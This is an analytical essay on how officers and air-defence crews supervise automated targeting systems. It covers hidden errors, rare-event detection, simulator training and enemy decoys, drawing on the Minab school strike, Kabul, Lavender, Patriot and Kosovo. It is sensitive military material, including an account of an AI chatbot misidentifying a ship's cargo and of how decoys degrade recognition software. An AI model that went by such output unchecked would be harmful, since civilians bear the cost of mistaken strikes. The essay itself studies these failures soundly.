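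Sometimes the attack itself seems to confirm the decision. On 29 August 2021, a US drone in Kabul struck a white car that commanders believed was carrying a bomb. Officials cited a second explosion as evidence of the bomb. The New York Times then traced the driver's day and found that he worked for an aid group. On 17 September, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed 10 civilians and that the second blast had probably come from a gas tank. *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported a counting rule with a similar effect. According to officials, the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

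The difference from medicine shows up when the possible outcomes are set side by side.

| Decision | What a radiologist usually learns | What an approving officer usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes, rightly | A biopsy confirms the cancer | The target is destroyed; an intercepted call or an enemy announcement may confirm who died |
| Says yes, wrongly | A biopsy clears the patient | The target is destroyed; a relative, journalist or investigator may object |
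| Says no, rightly | Nothing | Nothing |
| Says no, wrongly | A cancer may surface months or years later | Nothing, unless the target later attacks |

A radiologist can tell her false alarms from her correct calls within weeks, but an officer's wrong approvals look much like his right ones. Verification bias in medicine hides misses, while in targeting both false alarms and misses are largely hidden.

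The errors he does hear about may also make his decisions worse. If he declines to strike a rocket team, it may fire the next day, and everyone in the headquarters will know. But if he wrongly approves a strike on a family, he won't hear about it unless someone outside takes up the case. If people learn from the mistakes they hear about, he should drift towards approving more strikes, although nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

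An air-defence crew is more likely to find out whether it was right. Wreckage shows when the crew has shot down a friendly aircraft, and a missile it fails to stop explodes. The crew's problem is that it rarely fires. The lack of feedback therefore matters most for the officer who approves targets, whose job is otherwise the most like a radiologist's.

### Counts from the ground

The force that carried out a strike often decides whether it was a mistake, using the same sensors that may have misled it. *In Search of Answers* (Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School Human Rights Clinic, 2020) reviewed 228 US military investigations into civilian casualties and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them.

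For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 airstrike sites in northern Iraq soon after Islamic State lost control of them. They interviewed survivors and officials, looked for bomb fragments and nearby military targets, and checked 103 strikes in three areas against the records of the US-led coalition. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians. That was 31 times the rate in the coalition's own figures for Iraq, which was about one in 157.

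One of the survivors was Basim Razzo, whose wife, daughter, brother and nephew died when the coalition bombed the family's two houses in Mosul. The coalition had posted a video of the strike online and described the target as a car-bomb factory. The strike remained a success on the official record until the reporters pursued the case.

An attack on a real military target can kill people nearby, so a strike that kills civilians isn't necessarily a supervisor's error. But Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that had killed civilians. Those strikes make up roughly one in ten overall, which is closer to a rate of wrong approvals. The figure is still uncertain because the three areas may not represent the campaign, a fighter could have been there and left no trace, and witnesses can have reasons to conceal a fighter's presence.

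Those doubts apply less to Khan's later work, which started from the military's own files. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), she examined more than 1,300 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties and visited many of the sites. The military had attributed 4% of its cases to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites she visited, the figure was 17%, and those cases accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. So even when the military accepted that it had killed civilians, it often didn't record that it had mistaken them for fighters, an error a supervisor could learn from.

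### Two hundred approvals

Suppose an officer approves 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A quarter of the errors ever come to light. He and his commander know of 5 mistakes in 200, so a true error rate of 10% looks like 2.5%:

$$\text{apparent error rate} = \text{true error rate} \times \text{share discovered} = 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$$

A quarter may be too high an estimate. If the gap Khan and Gopal found held everywhere, the coalition had recognised only about one in 31 of the strikes that killed civilians.

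An officer's apparent error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of his errors is discovered. An apparent rate of 2.5% is accurate if every error comes to light, but the true rate is 25% if only a tenth do. If the army cuts the staff who look for errors, and the share discovered falls from 25% to 10%, his apparent rate drops from 2.5% to 1% while his decisions are as bad as before. Conversely, an army that starts looking harder for errors will seem to be making more of them.

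Undiscovered errors encourage over-reliance because they make a machine that is wrong in one case out of ten appear to be wrong only a quarter as often. An officer who matched his checking exactly to the record he had been shown would still check far too little. A lecture on automation bias wouldn't correct this, because the fault would lie in the record.

The five errors the officer sees are also a skewed sample, likely to involve many deaths, a famous building or a survivor who can reach a journalist. He may learn to look out for hospitals without learning about the outdated address that caused several of the other 15.

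### Who keeps the records

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to prevent and assess civilian harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed officials, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled most of them. Staff across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. These teams also reviewed targets before strikes, so the cuts probably both allow more errors and hide more of them.

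Records about the software may be no better. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the US was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI was involved. Hehir is campaigning for a treaty, and her article doesn't reproduce the reply. But an army that doesn't log which recommendations came from software can't work out how often its officers accept bad ones.

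In 2019 Britain's Ministry of Defence told the campaign group Action on Armed Violence that the Royal Air Force had killed or injured 4,315 enemy fighters and one civilian in Iraq and Syria since September 2014. Such a low civilian figure would be remarkable in a campaign that included the bombing of Mosul and Raqqa, though it could reflect great care. In Raqqa alone, Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars (2019), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition as a whole, about ten times the number it had acknowledged. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for Action on Armed Violence, still criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm as Britain plans to automate more of its targeting.

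### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

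The likely cause was old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on a preliminary inquiry, reported that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so this remains the best available explanation and not an official finding.

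People in the system had the correct information years earlier. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The officers who later worked from that database saw the site listed as a military facility.

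Accounts differ on the software's role. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's system for combining intelligence and proposing targets, and expected it to flag stale information. That would be an error of omission. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the automation was right and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true of different staff or different parts of the process. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

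Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible for the Minab school strike, but the administration at first publicly blamed Iran. Outside weapons analysts and reporters then corrected the public account. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that the analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. Reporters obtained the preliminary findings in March. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still demanding the results, and in late September the US had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

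The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so those people presumably know it was a mistake. Palantir has changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says this has already caught some anomalies. It is unknown whether officers who approved other targets that day have heard anything about their own decisions. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the same database held other outdated entries, outsiders would have seen little sign of a mistaken strike on an empty workshop.

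### The Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military nearly acted on a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

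CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that the story doesn't include how the error was discovered. He calls it an apparent textbook case of automation bias. It may be, depending on what other evidence the analyst had and ignored, which hasn't been reported either. The formatting is more instructive, because officers are used to trusting documents that look like that, and the second use of AI removed a visible sign that the first might need checking.

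The military caught this error before anyone boarded, in time to call off the operation. If the boarding had gone ahead, the military would probably still have discovered the error, because a boarding party opens the containers, but the consequences would have been much worse. A missile strike would have sunk the ship and the evidence with it. One source told CNN that this wasn't the only false report of its kind, but nobody has published a count, so we can't tell from this episode whether such errors are usually caught.

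### A random sample

An independent review of a random sample of supervisors' decisions, both approvals and rejections, would show how often they are wrong. The sample should be random so that inconspicuous errors are as likely to be reviewed as obvious ones. Reviewers should use evidence that the original officer didn't have, such as site visits, witnesses or newer images, and shouldn't know what he decided. He would then need to see the result of each case while he still remembers his reasons. An army could also test whether feedback improves supervisors' decisions by giving some units their results later than others. Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates is a reason not to assume that it does.

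One unit makes too few decisions to estimate the error rate precisely, but the sample needn't be huge. If reviewers check 50 approvals and find 5 wrong, the exact 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 3% to 22%. If they find 30 wrong in 300, it runs from 7% to 14%, which is precise enough to show that a claimed rate of 2.5% is too low.

Israel may have done a limited version of this. Keating mentions reports that Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members, was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, traced that figure to intelligence staff who checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections. The army disputes his account of how it used the system. If the check took place as he describes, the staff compared the software's selections with the army's own view of who belonged to Hamas.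 They didn't examine who died in the strikes or which fighters the software had missed. Abraham reports that the army used the result to justify relying on the system more.

Strikes are hard to review afterwards. Khan and Gopal could reach their sites only once Islamic State had gone. Officers who expect a reprimand will resist, and governments will want to classify the findings. For targets that don't move, an army could avoid some of these problems by drawing the sample before the attack and sending those cases to a second team with fresh images. Minab was such a target, and the football pitch was visible in recent satellite photographs.

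## How rare real engagements are, and whether simulators make up for it

Reviewing a sample of decisions helps only a supervisor who makes many of them. A Patriot crew can watch its displays for a whole deployment without firing, while an officer who approves targets may decide 50 cases in a day. Both lack practice with the event that matters most, because real attacks are rare for the crew and wrong recommendations are rare for the officer.

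The crew's nearest civilian counterpart is a pilot, who may never have a real engine fire in her career but has to handle the first one correctly. The officer is more like an airport baggage screener or a radiologist reading screening mammograms, who works through long series of cases that are nearly all fine. Airlines train pilots in simulators, and airports add pictures of guns to the X-ray images of real suitcases. Whether either method would work for weapons supervisors depends partly on why people miss rare things.

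### Two ways to miss something rare

The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection over time when someone watches for an occasional signal. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it during the Second World War because British radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. An air-defence crew on a quiet night has much the same job, but the stakes are higher.

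In experiments like this the signal disappears after a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. But even when people can look for as long as they like, they miss a larger share of rare things than of common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

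Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The cases had invented names, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a plant. Adding them raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the group had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six.

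One reading took place at work and the other in a laboratory, so they differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would be expected to try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so motivation probably doesn't explain the gap. Interruptions or a heavy workload might still explain part of it.

The effect also applies to rare kinds of target within a search. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of rounds of a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. An officer may therefore catch the usual sort of mistake in a target list, such as a blurred vehicle, and still miss a kind he sees once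 a year.

### How much evidence it takes to say no

People can miss more targets because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two causes. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the true shift is smaller than the average.

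Demanding more evidence for something rare is often sensible. Suppose that a share $p$ of recommendations is wrong, and that an officer notices some detail $e$ in the image. He should refuse the target if

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}{P(e \mid \text{sound})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{approve}}}$$

where $C_{\text{refuse}}$ is the cost of refusing a sound target and $C_{\text{approve}}$ is the cost of approving a wrong one. If the costs are equal and half of all recommendations are wrong, any detail that is more likely with a wrong target than with a sound one is reason enough to refuse. If one in 100 is wrong, the detail has to be 99 times as likely.

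Suppose an officer notices a detail that is 20 times as likely when the recommended target is wrong as when it is right. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is still only about 17%. An officer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should approve the strike. But if killing the wrong people is more than about five times as bad as letting a real target go, he should refuse. An officer who has come to judge only by how likely he is to be wrong will approve strikes that he would refuse if he also considered how bad each mistake would be.

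By the same reasoning, an air-defence crew's errors should change with the situation. In a quiet month an attack is unlikely, so the crew may be slow to believe that a missile is real. When missiles arrive every night, the rare case is a friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile, and the crew is more likely to miss the mistake. Patriot's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003 fit this pattern, though two cases are too few to test it.

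Telling people the result after every case seems to make the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get immediate feedback while searching for rare targets are mostly told that nothing was there, which strengthens their habit of saying so. Summary feedback after a block of cases had no such effect, although that result comes from a single publication. An army that reviews its officers' decisions might therefore do better to give feedback in batches that include plenty of errors than to tell officers "correct" after one decision after another.

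Without feedback, people may err in the opposite direction and start putting borderline items into a category as it becomes rarer. An earlier study found this in a simple sorting task, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found it in their own tests when people got no feedback. Searches for hidden objects have not reliably shown this reversal. But on this evidence, an idle crew that never hears whether a doubtful track was harmless could become either slower or quicker to judge a track hostile.

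### Eleven clean cases

Rarity also makes it hard to learn how reliable a system is. Suppose that one label in 100 is wrong and a crew sees 11 labels, as many as there were US Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion. The chance that it meets no error is

$$0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$$

So nine crews out of ten would come home having seen a perfect system.

The calculation also runs the other way. After $n$ cases without an error, the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the record is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

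$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in $n$ cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%. The shortcut is rough when $n$ is small. For 11 cases without an error, the exact limit is 24%, so a crew with that record can't rule out that the system is wrong about one time in four.

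An officer who decides 50 cases a day reaches 300 in six working days, so he could learn the error rate quickly if he recognised every error. If he finds out about only a quarter of the errors and the true rate is 1%, he needs about 1,200 cases to have a 95% chance of hearing of at least one.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every case has the same chance of error. One outdated entry in a database can produce several wrong targets in the same town. A system may also do well for months over a desert before it has to work beside a busy airport. When conditions change that much, the earlier record without errors is weak evidence, and the crew should treat $n$ as close to zero.

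### What simulators do for pilots

Simulators can let people practise every year for an emergency they might face once in a career. There is good evidence that this kind of practice works when the task is known in advance. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed both initial and recurrent computer training to reach and keep a high detection rate, and international rules require this training.

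Simulators are less convincing as preparation for surprises, such as the false airspeed readings that caught out Casner's pilots. Trainees in a simulator test also know that something will go wrong, which they don't know on duty. In the mammography study, radiologists caught 88% of cancers in a laboratory test where half of the cases had cancer, but 70% in the clinic. If the gap were similar for air defence, a crew that caught 88% of wrong labels in a simulator test would catch about 70% on duty. Nobody has run this comparison with weapons, so the gap could be larger or smaller, but an army that certifies crews only in tests where they expect trouble is probably measuring their best performance.

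### Fake guns in real suitcases

Airports test their screeners on the job. A system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to take remedial training.

This seems to be one of the few approaches that reduce the prevalence effect itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. Other experimenters let people take back their last answer, because someone who presses the same key hundreds of times may press it again by mistake.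 This reduced misses in easy searches but, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, helped only marginally in hard ones. A short pause between approving a weapon's launch and the launch itself would also let an officer catch a slip of the finger, but it would not correct a mistaken belief that the target was valid.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something close to the airport method. Students looked for a T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 test displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no rise in false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter,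 students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because the test displays drew people's eyes towards similar shapes and did not make them search more thoroughly overall.

Fake threats prepare people for the kinds of threat that someone thought to include. If an army added fake recommendations based on outdated addresses to an officer's list, he would probably become better at spotting outdated addresses, but he might be no better at noticing a wedding party that the software had labelled a convoy.

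The number of test cases also matters. Evans and colleagues suggest planting known cases as a routine audit, and the few they used could measure performance without changing it. In Becker's first experiment, where the tests did change behaviour, one display in six was a test. At that rate, an officer with 50 real cases would need ten fake ones, and the work would take a fifth longer. A second reviewer may be as good a use of the time, at least in medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

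Planting test cases on a live weapon is also dangerous. For an officer in the loop, the software could block the launch and reveal the test as soon as he approved the attack, much as the hospital system kept the planted mammograms out of official records. That safeguard would have to work every time. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live displays of the American missile-warning system, and fighters took off before officers established that no missiles were coming.

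Fake attacks on an idle crew's screen carry two further risks. A crew that has seen many tests may mistake a real attack for another test. A crew that comes to expect attacks may need less evidence before it fires, which is dangerous if the track is an airliner. It seems safer to test such a crew with fake labeling errors than with fake attacks, and to run the tests in a simulator during the watch instead of on the live display.

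### What a weapons simulator can copy

A flight simulator can reproduce an engine failure accurately because engineers know how engines fail. A weapons simulator can copy the crew's controls, screen layout, firing rules, and the speed of previously tracked missiles, but its designers have to guess what an enemy will do next.

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017) describes a set of computer exercises for new Patriot crew members in the US Army. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings built the trainer after interviews with experienced Patriot soldiers, because a new operator might otherwise wait years to meet the kind of problem it poses. Trainees see still pictures of a radar display during a fictional war, decide what to do, and select the facts that influenced them. The computer then scores how closely their choices match those a panel of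 experts agreed on.

The researchers accept that these problems have no absolutely correct answers. Experienced officers are a reasonable guide to how Patriot behaves, but a trainee scored against their consensus learns to agree with them, even where they are wrong. Before 2003, Army crews believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and an exercise built on the consensus of the time could have taught trainees the same belief.

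In one scenario the enemy sent a swarm of Harpys, drones that seek out and destroy radars. The experts thought the swarm was far more important than some trainees did, and two of the trainees became visibly frustrated by their scores. Others complained that the data on enemy aircraft and missiles was out of date. The data was outdated because the researchers had used only public sources to keep the trainer unclassified.

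Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the five modules, which took a little over two hours on average. Most were enlisted assistants, and none was a commissioned officer of the kind who normally makes the firing decision. When they finished, they rated their understanding of 11 areas on a scale from 0 to 7, both as it had been before the exercise and as it was now. The ratings rose in all 11 areas, by just under one point at most, and six of the rises were statistically significant.

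This is weak evidence that the trainer works. There was no comparison group, and people who have just spent two hours on an exercise tend to feel that they learned something. Testing 11 areas also makes it more likely that at least one rise would appear significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0045, and the smallest in the study was 0.009, although this correction is overly strict when the same people answer similar questions. The area closest to the 2003 accidents, acting on the wrong classification of a track, was among the five where the rise was not statistically significant. Six of the 20 soldiers said that their earlier training had never, or only occasionally, required them to analyse data for this purpose.

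Graves and colleagues did not test performance in real engagements, or in a realistic simulator some months later, and they say they cannot tell whether the soldiers would make better decisions on duty. The Army could run the simulator test by training half of a group of new crews with the exercises and, six months later, showing all of them an unannounced wrong label in a full simulator.

### Crews that fight often

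Some crews have had frequent practice in real engagements, including Ukraine's drone units and those on American ships in the Red Sea. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report on Patriot training, suggests that frequent wartime missions may reduce errors of judgement, and that peacetime training often falls short of that level of practice.

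Ukrainian officials cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief credit drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Drone pilots get feedback that a Patriot crew never had. The drone's camera shows the approach, and a second drone often films the result. Under a government scheme, units submit the video and earn points for every hit that officials confirm. They can spend the points on more drones and other equipment.

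A drone pilot who flies several attacks a day learns how to hit a moving truck, where vehicles hide, and how jamming affects the video. Hitting targets meets both conditions for expertise, because the cues are regular and the result is clear within seconds. But the pilot usually chooses the target and flies the drone, so much of this practice teaches a different skill from supervising a machine that chooses targets.

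The video also shows much less about whether the pilot chose the right target. It can show that a man on a motorcycle fell, but often not whether he was a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. It contains nothing about the targets the pilot passed over. A unit also earns points for a confirmed hit but none for a correct decision to hold back. In the formula above, this increases what the pilot loses by refusing, so a pilot who responds to the incentive will need more evidence before he calls off an attack.

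Near the front line, where few civilians remain, that may lead to few mistakes. But if the same pilots moved to a town, they would bring a habit formed where almost everyone on the screen was a soldier, and the prevalence effect suggests that they would fail to recognize some civilians.

The officers who validate Avengers' targets before anyone fires are closer to weapon supervisors. Avengers, Ukrainian software that finds targets in drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. If one in 100 were wrong, there would be up to 120 errors a week, enough for a separate team to measure the error rate within days by checking a random sample. The article reports no error rate, but it raises the concern that tired reviewers will simply approve what the software proposes.

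The American crews in the Red Sea had better records to learn from. Ships there faced repeated drone and missile attacks from late 2023, and the destroyer USS Carney spent about ten hours shooting down drones and missiles one day in October 2023. Ships record what their radars and combat systems detect, and the Navy sent these recordings to specialists ashore, who returned advice on tactics and radar settings within days. Such reviews had once taken much longer.

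A combat recording is more useful than a strike video because it includes the tracks the crew did not engage. Analysts can compare it with the records of other ships and aircraft to find out whether a contact was a missile. The recording also captures the enemy's actual behaviour, which a simulator designer has to guess.

Almost everything that flew at these ships in an attack was hostile, so their crews got plenty of practice at recognising missiles but little at recognising a friendly jet that looked like one. The Gettysburg fired on two such jets despite the fleet's long experience, but its identification equipment was broken, so it is hard to say whether practice at shooting had made the crew worse at holding fire.

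The Navy could also use the recordings to replay a real night's attack to a crew in a simulator, adding a returning fighter whose identification signal has failed. The crew would practise on movements that an enemy really made and meet the rare case more than once. The replay would remain accurate until the enemy changed its methods.

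## An enemy who tries to deceive the system and its supervisor

An enemy army finds out what the other side's sensors and officers get wrong and deliberately gives them more of it, so their good record can go out of date. Pilots and radiologists don't face this problem with fog or tumours, which don't adapt to their mistakes.

### The same system on different cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target-recognition system is right on 99% of easy cases, such as a tank in an open field, and on 59% of hard ones, such as a tank under a net or a wooden copy of a tank. In trials, 10% of the cases are hard, so the system scores

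$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 59\% = 95\%$$

The enemy then puts out nets and wooden copies until 60% of the cases are hard:

$$0.4 \times 99\% + 0.6 \times 59\% = 75\%$$

The software is unchanged and as accurate as before on each kind of case, but it now makes five times as many mistakes.

Supervisors who learned to trust the system on the first mix make more mistakes than wary ones when its accuracy falls far enough. In the earlier invented example, the trusting air-defence crew made fewer than half as many mistakes as the wary one when the system was right 95% of the time. At 75%, the trusting crew makes about 183 mistakes in 1,000 labels and the wary crew 125. The trusting crew had matched its reliance to the system's record, as good training would have taught it to do.

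The crew may not notice the change for some time. If a quarter of the errors are discovered, the apparent error rate rises from about 1% to about 6%, which is close to the system's true error rate before the change. The share discovered may also fall, because a burning decoy looks much like a burning tank on video.

The transport formula could correct for the new mix of cases if anyone knew what it was, but the enemy sets the mix and can change it again. An army can still work out the worst case. If only the mix changes, the system's accuracy can't fall below 59%, its accuracy on hard cases. An average of 95% doesn't show that minimum, so a buyer should ask for accuracy on each kind of case. The minimum no longer holds if the enemy invents a new kind of case. For example, the system would score zero, worse than guessing, on a fake that fooled it every time.

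### Sharper eyes or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly with radar in mind, separates an observer's *sensitivity* from their *threshold*. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell two kinds of case apart, and the threshold is how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes.

Suppose an officer has to pick out decoys among proposed targets. The usual measure of his sensitivity is

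$$d' = z(\text{share of decoys he calls decoys}) - z(\text{share of real targets he calls decoys})$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If the officer spots 84% of the decoys and wrongly doubts 16% of the real targets, $d'$ is about 2. If he can't tell decoys from real targets, $d'$ is 0, however suspicious he is.

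Now the enemy builds better decoys, and $d'$ falls to 1. An officer who still requires as much evidence as before will spot only 50% of them. Headquarters warns him about decoys, and he becomes quicker to call something a decoy until he catches 84% again, but he now also rejects half of the real targets. The warning has lowered his threshold and left his sensitivity at 1. To raise his sensitivity, headquarters would have to describe a feature of the new decoys that he can see on his screen.

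A test that counted only the decoys he caught would rate the warning a complete success.

### What pilots hit in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces driving Albanians out of Kosovo. Serbian troops hid their vehicles and set out decoys. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives the results of NATO's later investigation of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators confirmed 26 kills on site, accepted 67 more on other evidence, and removed 19 reports as duplicates. Nine of the targets were decoys, and investigators could not confirm the other 60 strikes.

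Removing the duplicates leaves 162 reports. Decoys made up 6% of them if none of the unconfirmed targets was a decoy, and 43% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the inquiry can't narrow the range much.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) gives a lower figure for vehicles and guns of all kinds, 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the US Air Force on the campaign, and she defends NATO's count as rigorous and perhaps conservative. Investigators validated a strike if at least one source besides the aircrew, such as cockpit video, supported the report. This is a reasonable test of whether a bomb hit something but a weak one for decoys, because a decoy that fooled the pilot could easily look real on his video too.

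The better-known dispute is over how many tanks NATO hit. The Serbian army admitted to losing 13, and NATO claimed 93. Decoys could explain some of the gap, but so could bombs that missed and tanks that the Serbs towed away after they were damaged, and both sides had reasons to skew their numbers. The gap may therefore be a poor measure of how badly decoys fooled the pilots, though people often use it as one.

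Hitting a decoy doesn't prove that the pilot believed in it. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that decoys were hard to tell from real targets at medium altitude, and that pilots often didn't worry much about the difference. Targets were rare and bombs were plentiful, so they struck whatever they found, and if it vanished they concluded that it had probably been a decoy. In the terms of signal detection theory, they needed very little evidence to attack, which makes sense when a mistake wastes only one bomb.

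Deception does much more harm when the enemy hides among civilians. Haun saw Serbian troops take over civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules put off limits, and drive them from village to village. On 8 April a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to him. He flew over to check and saw that they were refugees. A week later, NATO aircraft attacked what their crews took for a military convoy and killed about 65 refugees, according to DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*, a US military news report. The report doesn't explain what those crews could see, or whether anyone had meant to mislead them.

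The article also covers the bombing of Korisa, a village in Kosovo, in May. US and NATO officials accused the Serbian side of using refugees there as human shields. NATO (1999) insisted that the target was legitimate because it had seen an armoured personnel carrier and more than ten pieces of artillery there, but it couldn't explain why civilians were present. If this is accurate, the observers identified the equipment correctly but didn't know who was beside it, a mistake that a count of decoys would not include.

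### The barn at Viti

In May 2010 Haun went back to Kosovo and visited six of the places he had bombed. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target from the air. At the sixth site he had inferred what the target was, and he was wrong.

On 11 May 1999, a drone spotted 20 Serbian vehicles moving into a large building, and other pilots from his squadron attacked it. The next day he found a long metal barn near the village of Viti. Intelligence had reported tanks in the area. There were freshly dug earth banks like those Serbian tanks used for cover, and muddy tracks ran from the banks to the barn. He got permission to attack, and the barn burned with the same yellowish-green smoke that the other pilots had reported. He counted it as a success for over a decade.

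The Serbian troops had left the barn the day before he bombed it. The owners had moved their tractor, their car and 60 sheep into it, and they were in the attached house when the first bomb hit. They escaped to the woods.

Nobody had planted false clues at Viti. Haun writes of the signs he relied on, "None of these indications was wrong." An enemy can produce hard cases without decoys, simply by moving overnight. Software that proposes targets by combining old reports with patterns in images would rely on the same kinds of signs and present them to the supervisor as a conclusion.

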